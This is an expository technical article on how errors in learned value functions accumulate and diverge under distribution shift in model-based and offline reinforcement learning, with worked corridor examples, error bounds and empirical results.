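# Error growth in learned value functions under distribution shift in model-based reinforcement learning

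## Value functions, learned models and the distributions they meet

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from the rewards that follow its actions. Many agents learn a value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a model that predicts how its environment responds, and it uses the predictions for training or planning. The agent fits its value function on some states and actions but then uses it on others, because its policy has changed, its model or a planner has produced unfamiliar states, or the environment is different. Small errors in the value function can grow considerably when this happens.

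### A corridor with three cells

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates it with a corridor of five squares in a column. The agent can stand in the middle three (cells 1, 2 and 3, from the top) and can move up or down. An episode, or one run of the task, ends when the agent enters either end square. Entering the bottom square gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0.

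A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness. The return is the sum of the rewards from time t onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. As a rule of thumb, γ = 1 − 1/T corresponds to an agent that looks about T steps ahead, so 0.9 means roughly 10 steps and 0.99 roughly 100.

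The value function V^π(s) is the expected return from state s when π picks every action. Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a and then follows π. With γ = 0.9 and the policy "always down", cell 3 is worth 1, cell 2 is worth 0.9 and cell 1 is worth 0.81. Going up once from cell 2 and then always down takes two extra steps, so Q(2, up) is 0.729. A policy that flips a fair coin in every cell has much lower values, about 0.67, 0.38 and 0.17 for cells 3, 2 and 1.

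These numbers all satisfy the Bellman equation, which ties the value of a state to the value of whatever comes next:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r + \gamma V^\pi(s')\right], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma Q^\pi(s',a')\right], \quad a' \sim \pi(s')$$

Temporal-difference (TD) learning turns the equation into an update. After a step from s to s' with reward r, the agent moves its estimate part of the way towards a target:

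$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\left[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\right]$$

Here η is the learning rate and the bracketed term is the TD error. The target r + γV(s') contains another of the agent's own estimates, which is called bootstrapping. Monte Carlo estimation avoids this by waiting for the episode to end and using the observed return, but that return is noisy because it adds up many random rewards. Q-learning, a relative of the TD update, uses the target r + γ max Q(s', a'), with the maximum over next actions. It aims to estimate the value of the optimal policy, whichever policy collected the data.

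Murphy works through Q-learning on the corridor with all estimates starting at zero and a learning rate of η = 1. In the first episode the agent reaches the goal, and the estimate for going down from cell 3 becomes 1. Cell 2 gets 0.9 in the second episode, and cell 1 gets 0.81 in the third. Each of these is 0.9 times the estimate for the next cell. An error would spread the same way. If the estimate for cell 3 were 1.2, cell 2 would get 1.08 and cell 1 would get 0.97.

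Larger tasks have too many states for a table, so neural networks replace it. In an actor-critic agent, the actor is the network that represents the policy, and the critic is the learned approximation of a value function. The critic estimates the value of a target policy, normally the actor's current one, and the actor shifts towards actions with high estimates. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual loop. The agent acts and adds each transition (state, action, reward, next state) to a replay buffer. The critic's update draws old transitions from the buffer but takes the next action a' from the current actor. The actor's update also uses states from the buffer but ignores the actions stored with them. So the critic regularly estimates values for actions that no earlier policy may have tried in those states.

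### Learned models and their two uses

A dynamics model predicts the next state, and usually the reward, from a state and an action. *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) treats fitting such a model as ordinary supervised learning. Training minimises the prediction error averaged over the states and actions that the data-collecting policy produced. For a small task, the probability of each next state can be estimated as the share of recorded attempts that ended there. If an action was never tried in a state, the survey's formula gives every next state the same probability. For example, if the agent has only ever gone down the corridor, its model of going up from cell 2 gives each of the five squares a one-in-five chance, although that move always leads to cell 1. A neural network also returns a prediction for every input, but it is harder to see how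 it fills such gaps.

Luo and colleagues also observe that a model, unlike a critic, is not tied to any one policy. It can therefore help evaluate policies that the agent has never run. This is much of its appeal, but it also exposes the critic to unfamiliar states.

The first use of a learned model is background planning, which trains the critic or the actor on transitions that the model generates. A rollout here is a sequence of states, actions and rewards from running a policy in the model.

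```
repeat:
    act in the environment; store transitions in the buffer
    fit the model to the buffer
    repeat N times:
        draw a starting state from the buffer
        roll the policy out in the model for k steps
        update the critic and the actor on the rollout
```

The second is decision-time planning, which searches through the model at the moment of acting.

```
at each real state s:
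    for each candidate sequence of H actions:
        run the sequence through the model from s
        score = discounted predicted rewards
                + γ^H × critic's estimate at the last state
    take the first action of the best sequence, then plan again
```

The terminal value is the critic's estimate, at the end of the sequence, of all the reward after step H. Dyna is the classic example of background planning, and *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives MuZero and PlaNet as examples of decision-time planning. Decision-time planning is slower, as Murphy notes, but it can fit the action to the current situation. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) found that background planning performed better in the classical versions. In modern versions, decision-time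 planning did as well or better, both when the agent learns its model as it goes and when it transfers to a new task. Neither kind of planning has replaced the other, and both depend on a critic.

### The distributions

Distribution shift is a difference between the states and actions used to train the critic and those on which the agent later queries it. At least five distributions are involved, so the term is of little use unless one specifies which of them differ.

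- The replayed data. Training on real experience fits the critic here. The buffer mixes transitions from many earlier policies or, in offline reinforcement learning, holds a fixed dataset from some behaviour policy, the policy that collected the data.
- The target policy's visits, meaning the states and actions that would turn up if the agent ran that policy in the real environment.
- The states imagined by the model. They depend on the policy and on the model's mistakes, and some may be impossible in reality. Rollouts tend to become less realistic as they move away from the real state where they began.
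- The states the planner reaches. A search scores many sequences that no trained policy would carry out. *Co-Learning Empirical Games and World Models* (2023) names the resulting weakness: the learned value function may not be well defined on the successor states that the model predicts. The chosen actions also take the agent to real states that its actor alone would not have visited.
- The inputs met after training, such as a new level of a game or a robot on a different floor. Murphy separates generalisation across the states of one environment from generalisation across environments, and this item usually needs the second.

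A shift in actions is a different thing from a shift in states. Write d(s) for how often each state occurs. The ratio between what a target policy π visits and what a behaviour policy β recorded then splits into two factors:

$$\frac{d^\pi(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{d^\beta(s)\,\beta(a\mid s)} = \frac{d^\pi(s)}{d^\beta(s)} \times \frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}$$

The first factor measures the shift in states and the second measures the shift in actions. Coverage, the extent to which the data represent what the target policy visits, is often expressed as an upper bound on such a ratio. Suppose every recorded episode starts in cell 2 and goes down. A query about going up from cell 2 then involves only a shift in actions, because the data include that state. Any query about cell 1 involves a shift in states.

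Distinguishing action shift from state shift matters because they arise at different stages. When a critic trains on a fixed buffer with one-step targets, both s and s' come from the buffer, so only the next action can be one the buffer doesn't contain. The state distribution shifts once the updated policy runs in the environment, or once a model or planner supplies the states.

A shift in states can do harm even without a critic. Levine and colleagues describe a result for imitation learning, in which a policy is trained on optimal action labels and errs at a rate ε on the recorded states. Over H steps, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes is a constant plus H²ε. The bound grows with H² because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where the error rate no longer holds, and the policy may then keep making mistakes until the end. If the policy can get labels on the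 states it visits, the bound drops to a constant plus Hε. With H = 100 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring the constants, the first bound is 100 mistakes and the second is 1.

### Value error and its measurement

Value error is the critic's estimate minus the true expected return of a named policy from the same state, or from the same state and action:

$$e^\pi(s,a) = \hat{Q}(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a)$$

A positive error means the critic overestimates the true value. The Bellman residual instead compares the critic's estimate with the expected reward plus the critic's discounted estimate one step later, so it does not involve the true value.

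Value error is defined only relative to a policy. For example, if a critic estimates the value of cell 2 as 0.6, that estimate is 0.3 too low for the "always down" policy but 0.22 too high for the coin-flipping policy.

An average error also depends on the states it is taken over. Suppose the critic's values for "always down" are exact in cells 2 and 3, but it gives 1.11 in cell 1, where the true value is 0.81. An agent that starts in cell 2 and goes down never visits cell 1, so the mean error over its visits is zero. Over a buffer with equal shares of the three cells, the mean error is 0.10. Despite the zero error on the agent's own path, a planner that looks one step ahead from cell 2 would go the wrong way, because it would score "up" at 0.9 × 1.11, or about 1.00, and "down" at 0.90.

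Published measurements of value error differ in which policy's returns they compare with the value estimates. Q-learning has no separate actor, and *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) recounts that the study introducing Double DQN, a variant of deep Q-learning, therefore compared estimates made during training with the returns of the final greedy policy. Early in training, that gap also includes the policy's later improvement. *Solving Continuous Control with Episodic Memory* (2021) compares the critic's estimates with stored returns from past policies and with fresh returns from the current one. The stored returns were always lower than the estimates, but they came from older, weaker policies, so only the fresh returns isolate the critic's error. Some agents have two current policies. In TD-MPC2, a planner chooses the actions while the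 critic's training target uses a separate learned policy, and the error measured against one may differ from the error measured against the other.

The cleanest protocol for measuring a critic's error is probably that of Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*. At intervals during training, they averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states. To estimate the true value, they ran 1,000 episodes with the current policy, starting from states drawn from the replay buffer, and averaged the discounted returns. The error is therefore defined for the current policy and the buffer's states. On two simulated locomotion tasks, the critic of DDPG, a widely used actor-critic method, clearly overestimated. The protocol needs a simulator that can restart from any stored state, which is seldom possible with a physical robot. *Addressing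 Maximization Bias* describes a less demanding version, which compares the critic's estimates for the state-action pairs the agent encounters during its normal operation with the returns that follow. This measures the error only on the state-action pairs that the policy visits.

Several things can spoil the comparison. One is truncation. *Balancing Value Underestimation and Overestimation with Realistic Actor-Critic* (2021) defines its bias with infinite-horizon returns, yet its simulated runs stop at a step limit. How much that matters depends on where a run starts. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the full value is 100. A run of 1,000 steps collects practically all of it. A run that starts 100 steps before the limit collects about 63, and a perfect critic would then seem to overestimate by 37. (If training itself treats the time limit as a real ending, the critic's target is a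 truncated return too, and the objection loses most of its force.)

Entropy bonuses can similarly distort measurements of a critic's error. Soft actor-critic, another common method, adds a bonus for policy randomness to the reward, and its critic estimates the return with these bonuses included. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 per step adds up to about 10, so a correct critic would look about 10 too high when compared with returns that count only rewards. With continuous actions, the bonus can also be negative, which would hide real overestimation. Adding the same bonuses to the simulated returns corrects the comparison.

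Averaging only over start states is convenient because every simulator can reset to them, but it tests the critic in a narrow region that training data usually cover well. In the corridor example, with every episode starting in cell 2, the measured error would have been zero. An average over a wide set of states can also mislead. If nine estimates in ten are 1 too low and the tenth is 9 too high, the mean error is zero, but an agent that looks for the highest estimate will find the overestimated one.

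Errors in a critic grow in three ways. First, bootstrapping copies an error in one state's value estimate into the estimates for the states that lead there, and under distribution shift this can make the estimates grow without bound. Second, choosing actions with high estimated values, whether through a maximum in the update, an actor or a planner, favours actions the critic has overestimated. Third, an inaccurate model gives the critic, in training or in planning, states and rewards that the real environment would not have produced.

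## How one-step errors add up to value errors

A critic's Bellman residual is easier to obtain than its value error because it requires only single steps rather than whole returns. An exact identity relates the two, and most of the theory on error growth in value functions builds on this identity.

### The residual identity

Write P^π for the operator that takes any function of states and actions and returns its expected value one step later, when the target policy π picks the next action. With r as the expected reward, the critic's Bellman residual is

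$$\varepsilon = \hat{Q} - (r + \gamma P^\pi \hat{Q})$$

The true value function satisfies the Bellman equation, so its residual is zero. Subtracting its equation from the critic's removes the reward and leaves only the value error e:

$$\varepsilon = e - \gamma P^\pi e = (I - \gamma P^\pi)\,e$$

$$e = (I - \gamma P^\pi)^{-1}\varepsilon = \varepsilon + \gamma P^\pi \varepsilon + \gamma^2 (P^\pi)^2 \varepsilon + \dots$$

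The value error at a state and action is therefore the discounted sum of the residuals along the target policy's path, starting from that state and action. When the estimate of 1.2 for cell 3 spreads through the corridor, the values of cells 2 and 1 are also wrong, by 0.18 and 0.16, even though only cell 3 has a residual (0.2).

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, write the identity as an average:

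$$e(s,a) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s',a')\sim d^\pi(\cdot\mid s,a)}\left[\varepsilon(s',a')\right]$$

Here d^π(· | s, a) is the share of discounted time that the policy spends at each state-action pair, starting from (s, a). If the residual is 0.1 everywhere, the value error is 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 1 at γ = 0.9 and 10 at γ = 0.99.

That calculation assumes that all residuals have the same sign. If they alternate between +0.1 and −0.1 along the policy's path, they mostly cancel, and the value error at γ = 0.99 is only about 0.05. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that these two cases are the extremes. With γ = 0.99 and an average absolute residual of 1 over the target policy's visits, the average absolute value error can be anything from about 0.5 to 100. Adding the same constant to every true value produces the upper extreme for any environment and policy. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is therefore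 exact for a uniform bias but greatly overestimates the value error when residuals change sign.

### What the data leave out

The average in the identity runs over the target policy's visits, but training makes the residual small on the data. The usual way to connect the two distributions is the concentrability coefficient, the largest density ratio between them. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) defines it as

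$$C^\pi = \max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

where μ is the distribution of the data and d^π is the policy's discounted distribution from the start state. Replacing one distribution by the other costs at most this factor, so for the value error at the start

$$|e| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}|\varepsilon| \;\le\; \frac{C^\pi}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}|\varepsilon|$$

For example, let rewards lie between 0 and 1 and let γ be 0.99, so no value can exceed 100. Suppose 0.1% of the data comes from a region where the target policy spends 5% of its discounted time, and the critic's residual is 10 in that region and zero elsewhere. Averaged over the data, the residual is 0.01, which looks small. Averaged over the policy's visits, it is 0.5, and the value error at the start is 0.5/(1 − γ) = 50, half the largest possible value. If the data had matched the policy's visits,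 an average residual of 0.01 could have caused an error of at most 1.

The density ratio is 50, so the bound is also 50 × 0.01 × 100 = 50. The bound is exact here because the residual has only one sign and is confined to states where the ratio is largest. If the same average residual were spread evenly over all states, the true error would be 1, but the bound would still be 50.

Regression normally minimises squared errors, so the bound uses the square root of the coefficient, which is about 7 here. But this multiplies the root mean square of the residual, which is 0.32 because squaring gives more weight to the rare large errors. The resulting bound is 224, which is uninformative because it exceeds any value in the task.

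If the data omit the region, the coefficient is infinite and the bound no longer limits the value error. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states and no rewards, where the only recorded transition goes from the first state to the second. Both true values are zero, but a critic that assigns any number x, such as 50, to the first state and x/γ to the second has a residual of exactly zero on the data.

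### Low residuals with large errors in trained critics

Fujimoto and colleagues also tested whether this happens with neural networks on standard simulated robots. They took expert policies from a fully trained agent and collected data with noisier versions of them. The simulator is deterministic, so they could compute every Bellman residual exactly. They compared three ways to train a critic for the expert policy. Bellman residual minimisation adjusts the estimates on both sides of the Bellman equation until they agree. Fitted Q-evaluation fits the critic to a fixed target, then updates the target. Monte Carlo training fits the critic to the observed returns.

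With a million transitions from the expert itself, residual minimisation had the lowest residuals and typically the highest value error. The gap widened on off-policy data. On the simulated humanoid, switching from expert data to the noisiest data lowered residual minimisation's mean squared residual from 1.11 to 0.07 but raised its value error from 6% to 63% of the average true value. On the same noisy data, fitted Q-evaluation had a mean squared residual of 484 and a value error of 10%. It had a lower value error than residual minimisation on every off-policy dataset.

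As in the two-state example, when the data lack the next action that the expert would take, residual minimisation can lower the loss by changing the estimate for that missing action, which is much easier than learning the correct value. Fitted Q-evaluation can't do this, because its target stays fixed during each fit. It depends on the network generalising sensibly to the missing action, and if it doesn't, the estimates may diverge.

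A low training loss is therefore poor evidence that a critic is accurate. Fujimoto and colleagues did find a strong correlation between residual and value error among critics trained by the same algorithm, when errors were evaluated on the expert's own data. But comparing residuals across algorithms, or on data from other policies, is misleading.

### When the policy changes too

So far the target policy was fixed, but an agent that learns to act keeps replacing it. Approximate policy iteration is the textbook version of this process. The agent estimates the value function of its current policy, switches to the policy that is greedy with respect to the estimate, and repeats. Suppose that every evaluation is accurate to within δ in every state. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) credits Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1996) with gathering the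 first important bounds of this kind. Let L_k be the value that the policy after k rounds loses compared with the optimal policy, in the state where this loss is largest. In the long run,

$$\limsup_{k\to\infty}\; L_k \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\delta$$

The constant has three parts. A greedy choice can lose up to 2γδ in value when the estimate for the better next state is δ too low and the estimate for the worse one is δ too high. If the policy makes such a mistake at every step, the discounted losses can add up to 2γδ/(1 − γ). Each round of policy iteration can add that much new loss while shrinking the old loss only by a factor of γ, which accounts for the second 1/(1 − γ). *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) proves a related bound for a finite number of rounds t, with an extra term for the initial policy's loss that shrinks as γ^t.

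At γ = 0.99 the constant is 19,800, so an evaluation error of 0.01 gives a bound of 198, even though no value in the task exceeds 100. To guarantee a loss below 1, the critic would need to be accurate to about 0.00005 in every state. The residual would have to be even smaller, since the evaluation error may be 100 times the residual.

Most agents lose much less than this bound allows, because reaching it takes errors of maximum size and the wrong sign at every decision in every round. *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* (2007) notes that the guarantee improves if the policy or its value converges. If the policy stops changing, the greedy argument applies only once and the loss is at most 2γδ/(1 − γ), or 1.98 instead of 198. The loss also depends on the gaps between action values. In the corridor, "down" is worth 0.9 from cell 2 and "up" is worth 0.729. A greedy agent whose critic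 gives state values accurate to within 0.09 still picks "down" in all three cells and loses nothing. The general bound for δ = 0.09 and γ = 0.9 allows a loss of 16.2, even though the best return in this task is 1.

A further difficulty is the premise. Training controls an average error, and nothing in ordinary regression keeps the error below δ in every state. Munos derived the corresponding bounds for averaged errors, for policy iteration in 2003 and for value iteration in 2007. (Value iteration applies the maximising update to the estimate directly, without evaluating each policy first.) *Approximate Modified Policy Iteration* (2012) considers the later analysis by Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári (2010) the most refined. *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* gives a version that covers both algorithms:

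$$\limsup_{k\to\infty}\; L_k \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;C(\nu)^{1/p}\;\limsup_{j\to\infty}\;\mathrm{span}_{p,\nu}[\epsilon_j]$$

The errors ε_j are now those made in each round, and their p-th powers are averaged over a distribution ν, with p = 2 for squared errors. The span measures how much the errors vary between states. It ignores a constant offset, which is sensible because adding 10 to every state's value does not change the greedy policy.

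A bound on the largest one-step error requires no condition on the data, but it is very hard to verify from samples. Regression gives a bound on the average error, but the resulting bound on the value error then depends on the coefficient C(ν). Requiring C(ν) to be small is a stronger condition than requiring the same of C^π, because C(ν) has to cover all the policies that the algorithm may pass through and not just one. C(ν) is small when the environment scatters the agent widely whatever it does, and large when some policy can reliably reach states that are rare in the data. The latter is normal in robot simulators and mazes.

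The choice of algorithm can make the coefficient smaller. According to *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, conservative policy iteration, which moves only partway towards the greedy policy in each round, has a smaller constant than direct policy iteration, which switches completely. *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (2014) extends the comparison to more algorithms and ranks their constants. A smaller worst-case constant is an argument for changing the policy slowly, though it doesn't show that a particular agent will benefit.

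### Exponential growth with linear features

All these bounds grow with a power of 1/(1 − γ), because P^π only averages values, and an average cannot exceed the largest of them. A regression, however, can pass through its training points and return much larger values elsewhere, which bootstrapping then uses to compute the targets for the next fit.

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, built an environment in which this happens. It has a fixed horizon of H steps without discounting, and each state-action pair has a vector of d features. They made two assumptions that would be more than enough in supervised learning. The first, realizability, is that every policy's true value function is linear in the features. The second is that the data cover all directions of the feature space as evenly as possible. They proved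 that any algorithm still needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate the value of a given policy to within a constant error.

The construction has H levels, each with d/2 ordinary states and one special state. From an ordinary state, the first action leads to the special state of the next level and the second to the next ordinary state. A special state always leads to the next special state. The data contain every ordinary state and no special ones, but the policy starts in a special state. A special state's features are the sum of the ordinary states' features for the first action, divided by √(d/2). A linear critic's estimate in a special state is therefore √(d/2) times its average estimate for that action in the ordinary states.

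Suppose d = 20, so that the factor is about 3.16 per level, and all rewards are zero. If the critic is wrong by 0.1 in the special state of level 5, every ordinary state of level 4 has the same error, because its first action leads there. The linear fit then extrapolates to the special state of level 4 and returns 0.32 instead of 0. The error grows to 1 at level 3 and 3.2 at level 2. Over ten levels the total factor is 100,000, so to distinguish a policy worth 0 from one worth 1, the agent has to detect a difference of 0.00001 in the average final reward, which takes about ten billion samples.

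The result is consistent with the averaged bounds, because the special states have no data and the concentrability coefficient is therefore infinite. The construction shows that covering the features can't, in general, replace covering the states, and no algorithm can get around this limit with the same data. It is a worst case with features designed for the purpose, so it gives little evidence of how often a trained network behaves this way.

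Wang and colleagues also give an upper bound for the standard method, which fits a linear critic level by level, backwards from the last step. The bound on the squared error contains a product of shift factors, one per level. Each factor compares the features of the target policy's next step with those in the data. With a factor of 1.1 per level, the product over 50 levels is about 117. The product stays moderate only if the shift is very low or confined to a few levels.

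### Bellman completeness and coverage

The other way to avoid this problem is to make a stronger assumption about the function class. Bellman completeness requires the class to be closed under the Bellman update, so for every function f in the class, including wrong ones, r + γP^π f must also be in the class. (For control, the update takes a maximum over actions instead of following a fixed policy.) Realizability only requires the class to contain the true value function.

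Suppose the estimate is wrong by 0.1 at level 5. The correct Bellman update then gives 0.1 at level 4, both in the ordinary states under the first action and in the special state. No linear function of the features can match both values, because 0.1 in the ordinary states forces 0.32 in the special one. Under completeness, the fit could represent the correct update, so the error would stay at 0.1 plus any regression noise. As Wang and colleagues recount, Chen and Jiang (2019) had shown that with completeness and good feature coverage, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the horizon.

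Completeness is hard to ensure in practice. Enlarging a function class can only help with realizability, but it can destroy completeness, because the class must also contain the updates of all the added functions. *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (2020) does not assume completeness but requires a stronger coverage condition. Its algorithm builds a simplified model by grouping states and actions, and in its analysis errors spread according to that model's dynamics. The data must therefore cover what would be reached under those dynamics, not only what would be reached in the real environment.

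Wang and colleagues point out that a polynomial number of samples suffices if the agent can run its policy and fit the observed returns, because fitted estimates are then not used in later targets. However, *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (2021) proves that an agent can need exponentially many samples even if it interacts with the environment and the best action is better than the others by a constant margin.

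Work from 2025 and 2026 has narrowed down which combinations of assumptions are enough.

- Completeness cannot replace coverage. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline reinforcement learning theory, reports that without any coverage condition, neither completeness nor realizability for all policies makes the problem solvable with a polynomial number of samples that is independent of the number of states.
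- The way the data arose makes a difference. The same tutorial lists a result by Tkachuk and colleagues for data that a policy generated, with realizability for all policies and bounded concentrability. The error is proportional to C²d²H^{3.5}/√n for n samples. Doubling the horizon multiplies this by about 11, whereas in the construction of Wang and colleagues it squares the number of samples.
- Linear results don't carry over to general function classes. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) considers partial coverage, where the data need not cover every policy. With linear functions, partial coverage is enough if the class is complete and contains the optimal value function. With general classes the same three conditions are not enough. Neural networks are not linear, so the positive result offers them no guarantee.
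- For linear critics, a less demanding measure than the largest density ratio may do. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies LSTDQ, which solves for the linear critic directly. At γ = 0 this is ordinary regression, and what matters is how well the data cover the target policy's average feature vector. The paper extends this idea to γ > 0 and derives error bounds for finite samples.

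### Long horizons without a shift

The theory doesn't determine how much errors accumulate in a trained network when the data are good. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* by removing as much distribution shift as they could and varying the horizon.

Park and colleagues used a small test task called a combination lock, a chain of 256 to 4,096 states with two actions. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the end, and there is no discounting. The data cover all states and actions uniformly. They trained two versions of deep Q-learning for five million gradient steps, one with ordinary one-step targets and one with 64-step targets, which add up 64 recorded rewards before adding a value estimate.

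The two versions had similar TD errors, but the one-step version had much larger value errors, and its success rate fell faster as the chain grew longer. Its value errors also grew with distance from the end of the chain, as expected from the residual identity when the residuals share a sign. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target updates helped little or not at all.

Multi-step targets reduce the factor 1/(1 − γ) in the identity. For a fixed policy and n-step targets, it becomes 1/(1 − γ^n), which falls from 100 to about 2.1 at γ = 0.99 and n = 64. However, the n-step residual may be larger than the one-step residual. Summing many random rewards adds noise, and the recorded actions come from the behaviour policy. If those actions are poor, the target mixes their value with that of the target policy. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their approach implicitly assumes near-optimal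 behaviour within short segments of the data.

Park and colleagues then tested four hard simulated robot tasks, with datasets of up to a billion transitions. They gave the agents exact state information, removed goals that would require generalisation beyond the data, and checked that the same kind of data was enough for easier versions with fewer objects. The baseline, SAC+BC, is soft actor-critic with a penalty that keeps the actor close to the recorded actions. Its n-step variant uses n-step targets instead, with n = 25 on the puzzles and 50 on the other tasks. SHARSA, which they introduce, combines an n-step critic with a policy that first picks an intermediate goal and then the actions to reach it. The table gives success rates in per cent near the end of training.

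| Task | Transitions | SAC+BC, one-step | SAC+BC, n-step | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle with 20 buttons | 1 million | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| | 10 million | 19 | 40 | 95 |
| | 1 billion | 16 | 71 | 96 |
| Puzzle with 24 buttons | 1 million | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| | 10 million | 14 | 16 | 57 |
| | 1 billion | 16 | 36 | 71 |
| Moving eight cubes | 1 billion | 0 | 0 | 21 |

The one-step critic did not improve with a thousand times more data on the first puzzle and improved only a little on the second. With a billion transitions and one million training steps, n-step targets raised success from 5% to 82% on the fourth task, a humanoid in a giant maze. A network with 591 million parameters generally did not close the gap, and an ensemble of ten critics performed almost the same as the usual two.

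Multi-step targets did not help in every setting. With only a million transitions, they did worse than one-step targets on both puzzles, so they seem to need plenty of data. On the cube task they made no difference, while a two-level policy trained purely by imitation, without a critic, succeeded 27% of the time. The difficulty there was evidently in representing a long sequence of actions with a single policy, which a more accurate critic would not have solved. Park and colleagues measured value errors only on the combination lock, so the link from horizon to accumulated error in the robot tasks is inferred from success rates. That inference is plausible for the puzzles and the maze, where changing the targets alone raised performance.

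## Why temporal-difference updates can diverge on shifted data

The bounds on value error apply to any critic that training produces, but they don't guarantee that training converges. A temporal-difference update changes the value estimate for one state and, because states share features, often changes its own target too. On shifted data, this can make the estimates grow without limit, even when the critic could represent the true values exactly.

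The theory is most complete for a linear critic, V(s) = φ(s)ᵀw, where φ(s) is a fixed feature vector for state s and w holds the weights that training adjusts. A fixed point is a set of weights at which the average update is zero. The fixed point may be inaccurate. It may also be unstable, so that the updates move away from it even if it is accurate. Or the updates may approach it so slowly that training ends long before they reach it.

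### Two states and one weight

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) explains instability with Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's example. State 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself. All rewards are zero, so both true values are zero. The single feature is 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, so with weight w the critic's estimates are w and 2w, which are exact when w = 0.

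An update at state 1 has the target γ × 2w, which gives

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta(2\gamma w - w) = \left[1 + \eta(2\gamma - 1)\right]w$$

At γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of η = 0.1, each update multiplies the weight by 1.098, so after 100 updates it is about 11,500 times as large. Each update moves the estimate for state 1 towards its target, but the target depends on the same weight and rises nearly twice as fast.

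Updates at state 2 shrink the weight instead. The TD error there is 2γw − 2w and the feature is 2, so each update multiplies the weight by 1 − 4η(1 − γ), or 0.996. The shrinkage is small because the target falls almost as fast as the estimate. It takes about 23 updates at state 2 to undo one at state 1.

Now let a share p of the updates come from state 1 and the rest from state 2. At γ = 0.99 the average change per update is

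$$\eta\left[(2\gamma-1)p - 4(1-\gamma)(1-p)\right]w = \eta\,(1.02\,p - 0.04)\,w$$

The weight grows on average once p exceeds 4(1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ). This threshold falls as the horizon lengthens, so a smaller shift is enough to cause divergence. It is 33% at γ = 0.9, about 3.9% at γ = 0.99, and 0.4% at γ = 0.999.

A small difference between policies can cross the threshold. Suppose state 2 also has an action that returns to state 1. The target policy never takes it, but the behaviour policy does with probability q. If the critic trains only on recorded steps whose action agrees with the target policy, a share q of those steps comes from state 1. At γ = 0.99, the critic therefore diverges if the behaviour policy takes the returning action in 4% of its visits to state 2.

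Close to the threshold, the weight changes slowly whether it converges or diverges. When 3% of the updates come from state 1, the weight shrinks by about 9% in 100 updates, and when 5% do, it grows by about 12%. With noisy rewards, these two cases would be hard to tell apart in a short training run.

### The key matrix

For any linear critic, the average update is

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(b - Aw), \qquad A = \Phi^\top D(I-\gamma P)\Phi, \qquad b = \Phi^\top D r$$

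Φ has one row of features per state. The diagonal matrix D holds each state's share of the training data, and P contains the transition probabilities under the target policy. The fixed point solves Aw = b. Each update multiplies the difference between the weights and the fixed point by I − ηA. With a small learning rate, the weights therefore converge if every eigenvalue of A has a positive real part. In the two-state example, A is the single number 0.04 − 1.02p.

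The matrix D(I − γP) is the part of A that does not involve the features. If it is positive definite, meaning that xᵀD(I − γP)x is positive for every nonzero vector x, the updates are stable for any linearly independent features.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved convergence when the data come from following the target policy. D then holds the stationary distribution, the share of time that the policy spends in each state in the long run. Write ‖x‖²_D for the average of x(s)² over that distribution. The core of the proof takes two steps. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so

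$$\|Px\|_D^2 \;\le\; \sum_s d(s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)\,x(s')^2 \;=\; \|x\|_D^2$$

The equality holds because a state drawn from the stationary distribution still has that distribution one step later. Looking one step ahead therefore cannot increase the average squared value, and it follows that

$$x^\top D(I-\gamma P)x = \|x\|_D^2 - \gamma\langle x, Px\rangle_D \;\ge\; (1-\gamma)\|x\|_D^2 > 0$$

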